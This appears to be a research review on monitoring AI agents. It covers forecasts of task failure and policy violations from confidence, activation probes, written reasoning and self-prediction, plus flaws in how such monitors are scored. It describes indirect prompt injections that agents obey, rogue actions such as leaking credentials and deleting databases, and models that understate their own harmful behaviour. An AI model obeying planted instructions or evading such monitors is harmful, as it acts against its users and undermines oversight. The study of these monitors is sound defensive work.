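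In a small test, a second model, GLM-5.1, acted as an outside monitor, reading GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and looking for patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. Halfway through the runs, the monitor's AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.806 for the monitor. The test covered only one agent on one set of questions. Harder questions also probably cause more failed searches, so the 0.680 may partly reflect question difficulty.

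Early uncertainty was more useful in command-line tasks, where the AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.655 and 0.781 for three models. Li and colleagues suggest that a command changes files and limits what the agent can do next, while a failed web search leaves it free to start again. If so, the weak results on research tasks might not apply to an agent that sends emails or changes databases. The results also don't show that uncertainty predicts violations by such an agent, because an agent can be confident while it emails the wrong file.

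### Catching the decisive error

A monitor can look for the mistake that causes a run to fail instead of predicting the final grade. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step that, if done differently, would have let the system succeed. After every step, its monitor reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that identifies the faulty step and the agent responsible. The runs come from groups of cooperating agents working on mathematics, programming and general research tasks.

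The researchers often created examples with a known error by inserting the error themselves. They took a successful run, replaced one step with a faulty version, and kept the result only if the run then failed. For runs that had failed on their own, language models proposed the decisive step and further model calls checked it. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of prefixes that differ by one step, where the correct response is "continue" just before the error and "alarm" just after it. Further training rewarded the model for naming the step where the error occurred.

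On the test set, the monitor raised an alarm on 4 of the 169 safe runs (2.37%) and identified the exact step in 59.5% of the failed runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most accurate of the general-purpose models, identified the exact step in 54.0% of the failed runs but raised an alarm on 43.2% of the safe ones.

The false-alarm rate is impressively low, but it has three limitations. It is based on only four false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%. The paper counts a run as "safe" if it succeeded without errors, whether or not the agent obeyed a rule. The researchers also removed successful runs in which a tool call failed or a step strayed from its goal. Real agents often make such mistakes and recover, and those runs are the most likely to cause false alarms.

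Inserted errors may also be easier to recognize than natural ones. All the failed programming runs and most of the failed mathematics runs contained inserted errors, while most failures in the research tasks were natural. On a score that combines finding the exact step with avoiding false alarms, the trained monitor beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 30 points in programming and 27 in mathematics, but only 7 in the research tasks. The monitor also had the highest accuracy on Who&When, an outside collection of failed runs, at 57.7% compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. However, the percentages reported for that collection can't all be based on the same number of runs, so the models were probably scored on different sets of runs.

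The alarm may warn of failure well before the run ends, but it comes only after the decisive error, and the training specifically discourages any alarm one step earlier. If that error were sending an email containing personal data, the alarm would come too late to stop it.

### StepShield's timing test

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures violations instead of failures. Its benchmark contains 9,429 simulated runs by programming agents. In some runs, the agent takes an unauthorized action, such as sending out credentials, giving itself extra permissions or deleting a database. The first such action in each of these rogue runs is marked as the divergence step.

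The paper's main measure is the Early Intervention Rate, or EIR. If r is the divergence step and d is the step of the first alert, then

EIR(k) = (rogue runs with r ≤ d ≤ r + k) / (rogue runs with any alert).

The standard window is k = 3. The measure leaves out missed runs, so recall has to accompany it. These are the results on 108 rogue runs and 108 harmless runs of the same tasks:

| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | EIR(3) | Average first alert |
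|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 0.23 | 5.0 steps before divergence |
| 23 types of behavior limit | 24% | 25% | 0.08 | 5.3 steps before |
| Patterns, then a judge if unsure | 76% | 44% | 0.40 | 2.7 steps before |
| Language-model judge | 95% | 6% | 0.89 | 0.4 steps before |

A monitor that flagged every run at a random step would have an EIR of 0.24. The 847 patterns therefore had high recall, but the timing of their alerts was no better than random. The patterns match commands that look dangerous, which are common in ordinary programming work.

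The judge's score needs some caution because the judge did worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs. Its EIR fell to 0.59 and its recall to 62%, while its false-alarm rate rose to 36.4%, compared with 18.6% for the patterns. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to how they built the larger set, which used the same incident templates as the patterns. That explains why the patterns did better, but it is less clear why shared templates would make the judge do so much worse.

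StepShield gives full credit for an "early" alert at the divergence step or up to three steps afterwards, and no credit for an alert before it. It assumes that the monitor sees each action before the agent executes it, so an alert at the divergence step can still block the action, while one three steps later can only limit the damage. The judge's median alert came exactly at the divergence step, so it could typically block the first divergent action but did not predict it.

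### How to score an alert before the violation

PrefixGuard's evaluation and StepShield's score the same alert in opposite ways. In the invented example of the feedback assistant, the monitor flagged two leaks before they happened and a third only at the step where it happened. A forecaster would count the first two alerts as successes and the third as too late. StepShield's formula counts only the third, giving an EIR of 1/3. If a monitor's alerts come before the divergence step on average, Felicia and colleagues regard this as a sign that the monitor is reacting to harmless steps.

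Either convention can give absurd results. If every alert before the violation counts as a success, a monitor that flags every run at its first step has perfect recall and the longest possible lead, so the score must also include the false-alarm rate. If every such alert counts as a mistake, a perfect forecaster gets an EIR of zero. For example, in the invented automaton where exporting the data always leads to a leak two steps later, a monitor that alerts at the export is always right but would get no credit under StepShield.

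StepShield's convention suits its data. The researchers chose each divergence step at random, told a language model to write a run that goes wrong at that step, and checked that the earlier steps contained no detectable violation. Such a run should contain few real precursors, and any that did appear might be there only because the model was told in advance where the run would go wrong. Seeing earlier steps also helped the judge only a little. On the larger set, its EIR was 0.52 with only the current step, 0.59 with the five previous steps added, and 0.55 with all of them. Real agents, however, often have to do something recognizable before they can break a rule, as when the feedback assistant reads and saves personal data before sending it.

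The dispute is partly about whether an alert means that an action breaks the rule or that the run has become much more likely to break it. The first is false before the violation, but the second can be true several steps earlier. Checking it requires comparing the run with others.

The simplest comparison is with harmless runs of the same task at the same step. StepShield's pairs allow a rough version of this. The 847 patterns flagged 93 of the 108 rogue runs and 84 of their 108 harmless counterparts, so they would probably have flagged most of the rogue runs even without a violation. By contrast, PrefixGuard with H = 3 on τ²-Bench flagged 99.7% of failed runs and 12.3% of successful ones, a gap too large to be chance. But these runs come from different tasks, so the gap could still reflect the task rather than anything that happened during the run.

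Comparing runs at the same step matters because a monitor has more chances to raise an alert by chance in a longer run. A monitor that raises alerts at random, with a 5% probability at each step, will flag about 40% of runs within 10 steps and 64% within 20. If violating runs tend to be longer, this monitor will appear to predict violations.

A more direct test is to restart the agent from the moment of the alert. A team would save the state of the simulated environment at that point and let the agent continue from it 100 times without interference. They would do the same from runs of the same task that had no alert by that step. If 60 of the continuations after an alert end in a violation and only 20 of the others do, the alert marks a real rise in risk. If both numbers are 20, the alert came before the original violation by chance. Zhang and colleagues do something similar when they insert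 an error, let the system continue, and check whether it still fails.

Restarting would also correct the opposite mistake. Some runs that set off an alert but ended harmlessly were close to a violation and avoided it by chance. If 60 of 100 continuations from such a run leak data, the alert was a good forecast, even though both ways of scoring would record it as a false alarm.

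## Forecasts from internal activations and written reasoning

Restarting an agent many times from the same point directly estimates its chance of violating a policy, but this is too slow for monitoring a live run. A team could do the restarts in advance and train a probe to estimate the result from the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. The model already produces these numbers, so reading them adds very little computation.

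### Training a probe to forecast

Suppose the feedback assistant has just saved its working file. The team continues the run ten times from that point, and three of the continuations leak the data. The label for this prefix is 0.3. The team also records h, the list of activations at the last token of the prefix. After doing this for many prefixes, it looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that bring

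p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

as close as possible to the labels. The term w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. During a live run, the probe computes p from h alone.

These labels are more informative than a benchmark's final grade. When a run fails, the grade can't show that the agent would usually have succeeded from an early prefix, whereas resampling would give that prefix a label close to 0. But the labels are noisy. If the true chance of failure is 50%, the share of ten continuations that fail differs from it by 12 percentage points on average.

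In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on four open reasoning models (8 to 32 billion parameters), which write out their thinking before they answer. The tests covered six behaviors in single responses, not agent runs. Three were complying with a harmful request, obeying an instruction planted in the data, and siding with the user when the user was wrong. The other three came from multiple-choice questions, for example about seeking wealth.

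The researchers cut each response off after every sentence and had the model continue it ten times from each cut. In one example, the model complied with a harmful request in seven of the ten continuations when its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to", and in four of the ten when it began "Alright, so I need to". With so few continuations, this difference could easily be due to chance.

On new prompts, the probes predicted whether the behavior was more likely than not with 64% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model and the behavior. These figures are hard to judge without the base rates. The model gpt-oss-20b complied with 15.7% of the harmful requests, so always predicting a refusal would be right for about 84% of its responses. The test also included sentences from the final answer, where the behavior is already visible. The predicted probabilities are better evidence. Their average error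 was always smaller than the error from predicting the average rate every time, and was typically 0.1 to 0.2 for the first three behaviors and 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice ones.

### Detecting a behavior and predicting it

Researchers often train probes on text that already shows the behavior. To test whether such probes can also forecast it, Kortukov and colleagues trained a second set of probes only on activations from the final answers. These were much worse than the first set at predicting the outcome from the early and middle parts of the reasoning. The gap narrowed in the last third and disappeared in the final answer. The paper therefore distinguishes detection features, which reflect what the text already contains, from prediction features, which reflect what the model is likely to do. For the feedback assistant, a probe that recognizes customer records in an outgoing email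 might show nothing while the assistant is still working toward that email.

High detection scores are weak evidence about forecasting. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, trained probes to judge completed agent runs. Some of their test pairs had identical messages and actions and differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called. The outputs of three existing safety classifiers ranked these pairs no better than chance, but a direction in the classifiers' activations ranked up to 94% of them correctly. Activations can therefore hold information that is missing from a model's output. But the method reads a run only after it has ended, and its accuracy depended heavily on familiar data. On one model, the probe's average score across six benchmarks fell from 80.7 to 62.6 when the training data excluded the benchmark under test. The best existing classifier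 scored almost as high, at 61.1.

*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) presents a way to use detection features for forecasting. The researchers trained a network to predict the average activations during an answer from the activations on the prompt, then applied a detection probe to the predicted activations. This identified unwanted behaviors better than a probe that read the prompt's activations directly, although some of the gains were small.

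Kortukov and colleagues also used their forecasts to change what a model does. At each point in a response, their system samples several candidates for the next sentence, scores each with a probe, and keeps the one with the lowest predicted chance of the behavior. This table gives the share of responses that showed the behavior.

| Model | Complied with harmful request | With sentence selection | Obeyed planted instruction | With sentence selection |
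|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 70.2% | 29.0% | 61.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.3% | 35.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.7% | 3.3% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 52.0% | 32.3% | 86.0% | 77.7% |

These results are stronger evidence for the forecasts than the accuracy figures are. All the candidates at a given point follow the same prompt and earlier text, so a probe that only detected risky prompts could not distinguish between them. Sentence selection also damages the text less than adding a steering direction to the activations. On the DeepSeek model, adding a direction made the output less natural, by a standard statistical measure, in 9 of 12 tests, compared with 1 of 12 for sentence selection. The small reductions for planted instructions in two of the models are less encouraging for agents, which regularly encounter such instructions.

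### Signals before the answer or the tool call

In an earlier study, *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested how soon a model's activations indicate whether its response will be safe. They gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models, cut off the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer at once, and had an automated judge label the answer. They scored how well each monitor identified safe responses using F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. On one 7-billion-parameter model, a linear probe on the activations scored 69, GPT-4.1-nano reading the same reasoning scored 52, and random guessing scored 27. Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe in a test with 60 examples.

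On two of the other models, however, a text classifier matched or outperformed the probe on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold.

The forecast improved steadily as the model reasoned, with F1 rising from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. For a response 50 sentences away, probes reached an F1 of about 50 to 60 after 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, but only 35 to 40 after five or fewer. Probes trained only on completed reasoning forecast even better than those trained for each distance. This is consistent with the distinction between detection and prediction, because completed reasoning still precedes the response, so these probes were also trained to predict.

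For agents, the more relevant event is a tool call. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe on a model's activations can predict, before the model writes any reasoning, whether it will call a tool. The study used two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two collections of questions with lists of available tools. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped early in the reasoning, then rose almost to 1 by the end.

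Much of this early signal could reflect the model correctly recognizing whether a tool is needed, which depends on the question and the list of tools it has already read. But the signal also influences the decision. When the models were reasoning, adding or subtracting the corresponding direction at the highest strength tested flipped between 11% and 79% of their decisions, while a direction from an unrelated task flipped none.

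Most tool calls are harmless, so predicting that a call is coming is only a first step toward predicting a violation.

### Exposure to an attack and commitment to obey it

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in an email, web page or other content that the agent will read. A monitor could raise an alert because the agent has read such an instruction (exposure) or because it is going to obey it (commitment).

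An agent's exposure to a prompt injection is easy to detect from its activations. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models to tell whether the latest tool result contained an attack. With new kinds of task, attack and system prompt, the AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979, though the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same test data. When they rewrote attacks on two of the models until the agents obeyed, the probes still detected the attacks, with an AUROC that stayed above 0.99.

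*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) tested whether activations also show which agents will obey an attack. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B on office tasks from AgentDojo. In one case, the user asks when the next yoga class is, and a planted calendar entry tells the agent to send an email first. A run counts as unsafe if the model's next tool call names a tool that only the attacker's goal requires. Of 280 runs, 40 contained no attack, 99 contained an attack that the model did not obey, and 141 were unsafe.

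Each run has three steps: after the model reads the untrusted content, just before it selects a tool, and just before it executes the call. The longest possible lead time is therefore two steps, but both fall between the attack and a single tool call.

Sinha first trained a probe to separate the 141 unsafe runs from the other 139. It raised an alert before the tool call in all 141 unsafe runs, for a recall of 100%. It also raised one in all 99 attacked runs that stayed safe and in 18 of the 40 runs without an attack, for a false-alarm rate of 84%.

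The choice of comparison runs probably explains this. The probe compares a run's activations with the average activations of each group. Every unsafe run contained an attack, but 29% of the comparison runs did not, so the presence of an attack was a large, easily detected difference between the averages. A probe can also score above chance on the test by learning only this difference. A detector that identified attacks perfectly but had no information about commitment would rank every unsafe run above the 40 clean runs and tie it with the 99 attacked runs that stayed safe, for an AUROC of 0.64. If the test left out those 99 runs, the detector's AUROC would be 1.

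Sinha then trained probes on attacked runs only, comparing the 141 that became unsafe with the 99 that did not. Both groups were exposed to attacks, so a probe can't separate them by detecting exposure. The AUROC for predicting the unsafe call rose from 0.672 to 0.763 with the same type of probe. A logistic probe like the one described above reached 0.853, and a text classifier that only counts words and word pairs in the visible prompt reached 0.855.

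Two other models gave broadly similar results after retraining. The scores in parentheses come from a stricter test, in which no user task appeared in both the training and test data.

| Model | First probe: exposure | First probe: unsafe call | Retrained probe: unsafe call | Text classifier: unsafe call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 (0.795) | 0.855 (0.780) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 (0.856) | 0.945 (0.806) |
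| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 (0.905) | 0.921 (0.905) |

On Mistral-7B, the first probe mostly learned commitment, and it scored clean runs above attacked runs that stayed safe. Sinha points out that 313 of the 353 comparison runs for that model contained an attack, which would make exposure less useful for telling the groups apart. But the proportion was almost the same for OLMo-2-7B, whose probe learned both exposure and commitment, so it is hard to predict what a probe will learn from a mixed comparison.

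The retrained probe is still a weak basis for stopping runs. At a threshold that catches 90% of unsafe calls, it would also flag 34% of the attacked runs that stayed safe, and Sinha did not measure how often it would flag runs without an attack. On four other styles of attack, its AUROC fell to 0.572, while the simpler probe still scored 0.756 and the text classifier 0.794. The model always chose its most likely next token, so each combination of task and attack had only one outcome. The probe may have learned which combinations make this model obey the attack, which is useful, but the experiment could not test whether it would distinguish between two runs of the same combination that ended differently.

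Exposure can still be a useful warning where agents often obey attacks. On the main set of office tasks, 59% of the attacked runs became unsafe. But on the banking and messaging tasks, the same model obeyed none of 249 attacks, so every exposure alert there would have been false. Once the tool call is visible, a gate that checks the tool's name catches every unsafe call in this study, because the study defines unsafe calls by tool name.

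### Negative results

Sinha suggests that the choice of training runs may explain the negative results of Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), *Internal-state probes read the situation, not the action*. By Sinha's account, they found a direction in the activations that separated constructed examples perfectly, but it raised no alert in any of the 143 contexts they checked before the model's turn, or in any of 342 further cases where the model went on to act unsafely. Sinha's first probe instead flagged every attacked run, and neither method distinguished the runs that would become unsafe.

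Sinha did not reanalyze their data, so the explanation is untested. The two sets of results may also be closer than they seem. Fomin and colleagues' best probe for predicting future behavior had an AUROC of 0.801, and Sinha's retrained probe reached 0.795 on new user tasks.

Probes trained only on ordinary runs can also fail under attack. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on attack-free AgentDojo runs to predict whether the next tool call would be wrong. The probes predicted task errors, not policy violations. For Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC was 0.695 on ordinary runs and 0.431, worse than chance, when an attack tried to override the system's instructions. Using the model's uncertainty about the tool call's tokens to predict errors gave an AUROC of 0.758 under the same attack.

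The probes were mediocre even without an attack, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.70 across three models, so the attack explains only part of the failure. The comparison with uncertainty also isn't quite fair, because the probe uses activations from before the model writes the call, whereas the uncertainty measure can be computed only once the call is finished. The uncertainty measure could therefore help a gate, but it could not provide a warning before the call is written.

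Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, report a more positive result for agents that type commands into a computer. They trained a probe to recognize harmful steps, then applied it to the steps immediately before them. It flagged 92% of those earlier steps for one model (about 12 of 13) and 97% for another (about 30 of 31). The test set contained no harmless steps, so it gives recall but no false-alarm rate. The tasks were also malicious from the start, so the probe may have responded to the request rather than to an approaching harmful command. The probe did not reliably raise an alert when the user's request was harmless and the attack came from the environment.

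Simple features can match probes on other problems too. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested a probe for finding the step where reasoning goes wrong. The probe had access to the whole text, but in ten trials it never beat a rule that always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through.

### What the written reasoning reveals

Monitoring a model's written reasoning requires no access to its activations, and a person can check the evidence. But the reasoning can suggest the wrong outcome. In one example from Chan and colleagues, the model considers both sides, notes that the requested task is illegal, and then gives the harmful instructions anyway. Classifiers that looked for harmful content in the reasoning reached an F1 of about 52 on the test where the probe reached 69. Students who had studied 100 labeled examples did worse than students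 who had seen none, apparently because they had learned irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

A model's written reasoning can also justify a decision that had another cause. When Esakkiraja and colleagues added a direction to a model's activations to push it toward calling a tool, the model often justified the change in its reasoning. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without the added direction, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With it, the model reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. A monitor that read only this reasoning would have missed what caused the call.

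The text can still contain useful signal. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained copies of a reasoning model to read its prompt, reasoning and answer, then forecast how often the model would give the same answer again and how much each part of the prompt affected the answer. The trained copies were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text. The copies did worse when the researchers removed the reasoning, so the reasoning contained information that the two stronger models had missed. The questions were about mathematics, facts and logic, so the result may not extend to rule-breaking.

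Sinha's classifier predicted unsafe calls using only word counts from the visible text, which also suggests that how a monitor is trained may matter more than whether it reads text or activations. A general-purpose judge looks for reasoning that seems dangerous, while a monitor trained on one model's outcomes can learn which phrases precede violations by that model. Such a monitor would probably need retraining whenever the model changes.

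### Asking the model for its own forecast

A supervisor could also ask the model whether it is going to break a rule. Sinha gave Qwen2.5-7B the same context that the probes had and asked how likely it was that the context contained an attack and that the model would comply. Its answers separated attacked runs from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.985. They predicted its own unsafe calls much less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.615, which fell to 0.442 on other styles of attack, where 0.5 is chance. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and Sinha did not test a stronger one.

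In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a broader test that included frontier models. Twelve model configurations predicted how often they would show behaviors such as giving in to a user's objections or breaking a policy in different situations. The researchers compared the predictions with measured rates, using a correlation that is 1 when the predictions track the rates perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

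| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's view of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's view of itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's view of AI agents in general, from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was therefore no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Models were also less candid about themselves, estimating their own rates of harmful behavior at 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent. The frontier models predicted AI behavior better overall but had no detectable advantage in predicting their own.

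On two multi-step evaluations of simulated customer service, the models' predictions from the exact test questions had correlations of 0.11 and 0.22. The models were given only the opening of each task, so they had to forecast the whole interaction. Li, Yu and colleagues asked research agents for their confidence halfway through a task, when a model has more information, but the answers were also poor predictors of failure.

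### Short runs and long ones

The positive results for rule-breaking all come from short stretches of behavior, such as one response or the steps before one tool call. Even within a single response, forecasts tend to get worse as the predicted behavior gets further away. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes to predict what a model would do before it wrote its first word, and let the probes abstain when unsure. On a mix of malicious and harmless requests, the probes made a prediction about whether the model would refuse for 83% of the prompts, and more than 90% of those predictions were correct. Across the paper's experiments, accuracy tended to be lower for longer outputs, although the correlation was weak.

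Long agent runs are also harder to forecast because the activations at step 3 cannot reflect a web page the agent first opens at step 20. A probe can learn how often such pages lead to violations, but it has no information about this page's contents. In Sinha's study, the model had already read the attack when the probe made its first prediction, which is the easiest case for a forecast.

Studies of longer runs have mostly measured task failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, for example, trained probes on activations after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10 of programming runs and compared them with a predictor that used only the length of the run so far. To predict violations, a monitor could rerun a short-range probe after every tool result. The warning could come no earlier than when the agent reads the harmful content, which may be a single step before it acts on that content.

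## What remains when the task is held fixed

Most of the monitors for long runs predict task failure and are scored on tests that mix many tasks. A monitor could do well on such a test just by recognizing which tasks are hard, much as a supervisor could match Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor by looking only at the type of task. In October 2026, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured how much this affects scores, using public collections of runs in which the same model attempted the same task several times.

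### Where a high AUROC can come from

In their two-task example, the agent fails one of ten attempts at the easy task and nine of ten at the hard one. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90, calculated over the 100 pairs of one failed run and one successful run.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | correct |
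| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | wrong |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie |

With each tie counted as half, the score is (81 + 9)/100. Within each task there are only ties, so the AUROC is 0.50.

The general formula for this split is

A_pooled = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross,

where A_within uses only pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, A_cross uses all the other pairs, and w is the share of pairs that are of the first kind. If model-task combination u has P_u failed and N_u successful runs, then

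w = Σ P_u N_u / (Σ P_u · Σ N_u).

In the example, w is 0.18. It shrinks as a benchmark grows, because each new task adds many pairs between tasks and only a few within one. With 500 tasks, ten attempts at each and half of them failing, w is 1/500. Real values are lower, because on many tasks every attempt has the same outcome, leaving no pair to compare. The largest w in the study's main collections was 0.00068, so more than 99.93% of the pairs came from different tasks or different models. If a monitor in that collection went from guessing to perfectly telling apart runs of the same task, its pooled AUROC would rise by only about 0.0003.

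*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) already found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. A probe on a model's activations four tokens into its reasoning predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.849 across problems and 0.496 within them. When a test has only one attempt per problem, as in the published study that Bulut reconstructed, w is zero and the pooled score contains no information about individual attempts.

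### Predicting failure without watching the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared a difficulty-only predictor with predictors that use the first few turns of each run. The difficulty-only predictor scores a run by how often the same model failed its other attempts at the same task. SWE-agent and SWE-rebench are collections of programming runs, and LiveClawBench covers assistant tasks in ten domains.

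| | SWE-agent | SWE-rebench | LiveClawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 80,036 | 67,074 | 6,834 |
| Models | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| Runs that fail | 83% | 52% | 58% |
| Difficulty only, pooled AUROC | 0.945 | 0.974 | 0.985 (median over models) |
| Reading the run, pooled AUROC | 0.64–0.75 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.73–0.75 |
| Reading the run, within-task AUROC | 0.52–0.65 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.50–0.54 |

The difficulty-only scores are an upper range for what recognizing tasks could achieve, since a monitor has no record of earlier attempts at a new task. Predictors that could work on new tasks scored much lower. One that used only the text of the programming problem and the name of the code repository reached 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. But on LiveClawBench, the benchmark's own difficulty rating and the task's domain gave 0.826, which was higher than the score from reading the run.

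The 0.945 therefore doesn't measure how much of any particular monitor's score comes from difficulty. The within-task figures are better evidence, and they are close to 0.5 for most of the early checkpoints. On LiveClawBench, once the other attempts were known, even complete runs raised the pooled AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.923.

The problem also appears outside programming. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, scoring each run by the other attempts at the same task gave a pooled AUROC between 0.75 and 0.90, depending on the domain, the model and the agent's configuration. A published monitor with an AUROC in that range may not be detecting anything specific to the run it scores.

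### Later turns and weaker agents

On SWE-agent, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.543 after five, 0.599 after ten and 0.653 after twenty. Fewer than half the runs lasted twenty turns, so some of the rise could have come from shorter runs dropping out. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed only runs that lasted at least ten turns, the AUROC still rose over the first ten turns, from 0.509 to 0.598. They did not do the same check for the twenty-turn figure.

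On SWE-rebench, the predictor stayed at chance from turn 2 to turn 20. The contrast with SWE-agent is more likely due to the strength of the agents than to the different input features. SWE-agent's runs came from three Llama-3 models, and after ten turns the within-task AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest. SWE-rebench used a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. Using SWE-rebench's features on SWE-agent changed the results by at most 0.035.

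In LiveClawBench, AUROC also tended to be lower for more capable models, with a rank correlation of −0.66 across 17 models. It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These individual figures are rough because there are only about 60 same-task pairs per model. One plausible reason is that weak agents fail visibly, for example by repeating a command that doesn't work, while strong agents more often submit a reasonable-looking solution that is wrong. If so, monitors tested on older models will probably do worse on new ones.

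Better-designed monitors did not recover much more. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the monitor from *Automata from Agent Traces*, which reports AUROCs of up to 0.94. Their version matched the published result on complete SWE-agent runs (0.806 compared with 0.799), but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507. They also tested the released features of the predictor from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) on SWE-rebench. It reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 after five steps and still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

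EarlyEval is still useful for its intended purpose of making benchmarking cheaper. It cuts 13% to 26% of agents' steps and changes their measured success rates by one or two percentage points on average. For someone who only wants to know how many tasks an agent can solve, it's fine if the predictor recognizes the hard ones.

These predictors may also miss some signals. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared successful and failed programming runs in matched pairs and found that the order in which agents read, change and test code consistently distinguished the two. But it analyzed finished runs, so it doesn't show that the difference is visible early enough to act on.

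### Probes on longer runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which each attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. They fed the recorded tokens back through the models to get the activations at four points in the first ten turns.

The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. After correction for the number of tests, only one combination of layer and turn was better than chance, at 0.551 on Qwen. The probes could recover other facts very well, including the length of the run so far and, in some cases, exactly which repository the agent was working on. These facts help prediction across tasks but not within a task. Three simple measures of length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best Laguna probe at every checkpoint, but their within-task AUROC was about 0.50.

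The Laguna test was large enough that it probably would have detected a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but it could have missed one of 0.53. It also covered only the first ten turns and left out runs of more than 16,000 tokens, to save memory. Predictors that read Laguna's and Qwen's complete logs reached 0.656, so a probe might do better later in a run.

These results look much worse than those of *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which used linear probes to predict failure from the first round and saved a lot of computation. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks were different and stopping a run that will fail saves tokens whether the probe detected a bad run or just a hard task.

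Bulut did find some information about individual attempts, but it was concentrated in a few problems. Of 22 mathematics problems with enough right and wrong answers, three had failures that were easy to predict from the first few tokens. In two of the three, the failed responses were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. The average can therefore be near 0.5 even when a few tasks have an obvious warning sign.

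### How a checkpoint can reveal the ending

Many studies test a monitor after a fixed fraction of each run, such as the first 25%. This gives the monitor information it wouldn't have in use, because nobody knows when a live run has passed the 25% mark. If the monitor is shown ten turns, for example, the full run has 40. The monitor doesn't have to count turns explicitly, since a longer prefix also contains more tool calls and error messages. If failed runs tend to be longer or shorter than successful ones, the length is a good clue to the outcome.

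The rebuilt Automata monitor had an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% checkpoint, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn where it had read about as much. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614, so most of the monitor's apparent advantage over chance at the 25% checkpoint could have come from length.

Testing after a fixed number of turns or tokens avoids this problem. Results from the halfway point of a run, such as Li, Yu and colleagues' figures for command-line tasks, need some caution because the length of the first half reveals the length of the whole run. However, an agent's stated confidence reveals much less about length than a whole prefix does.

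### How good a monitor must be to save money

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also asked whether stopping bad runs early would solve more tasks with the same number of tokens. In their simulation, a scheduler picks a task, draws one of its recorded runs at random and adds that run's tokens to the total. If the run succeeded, the task is finished. Otherwise, the scheduler can try the task again later.

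The choice of tasks made a large difference to how many Qwen solved with 2 million tokens. It solved 53 when the scheduler took tasks in turn, 167 when the scheduler ranked them by another model's success rate relative to the tokens they required, and 173 when the scheduler had Qwen's true success rates.

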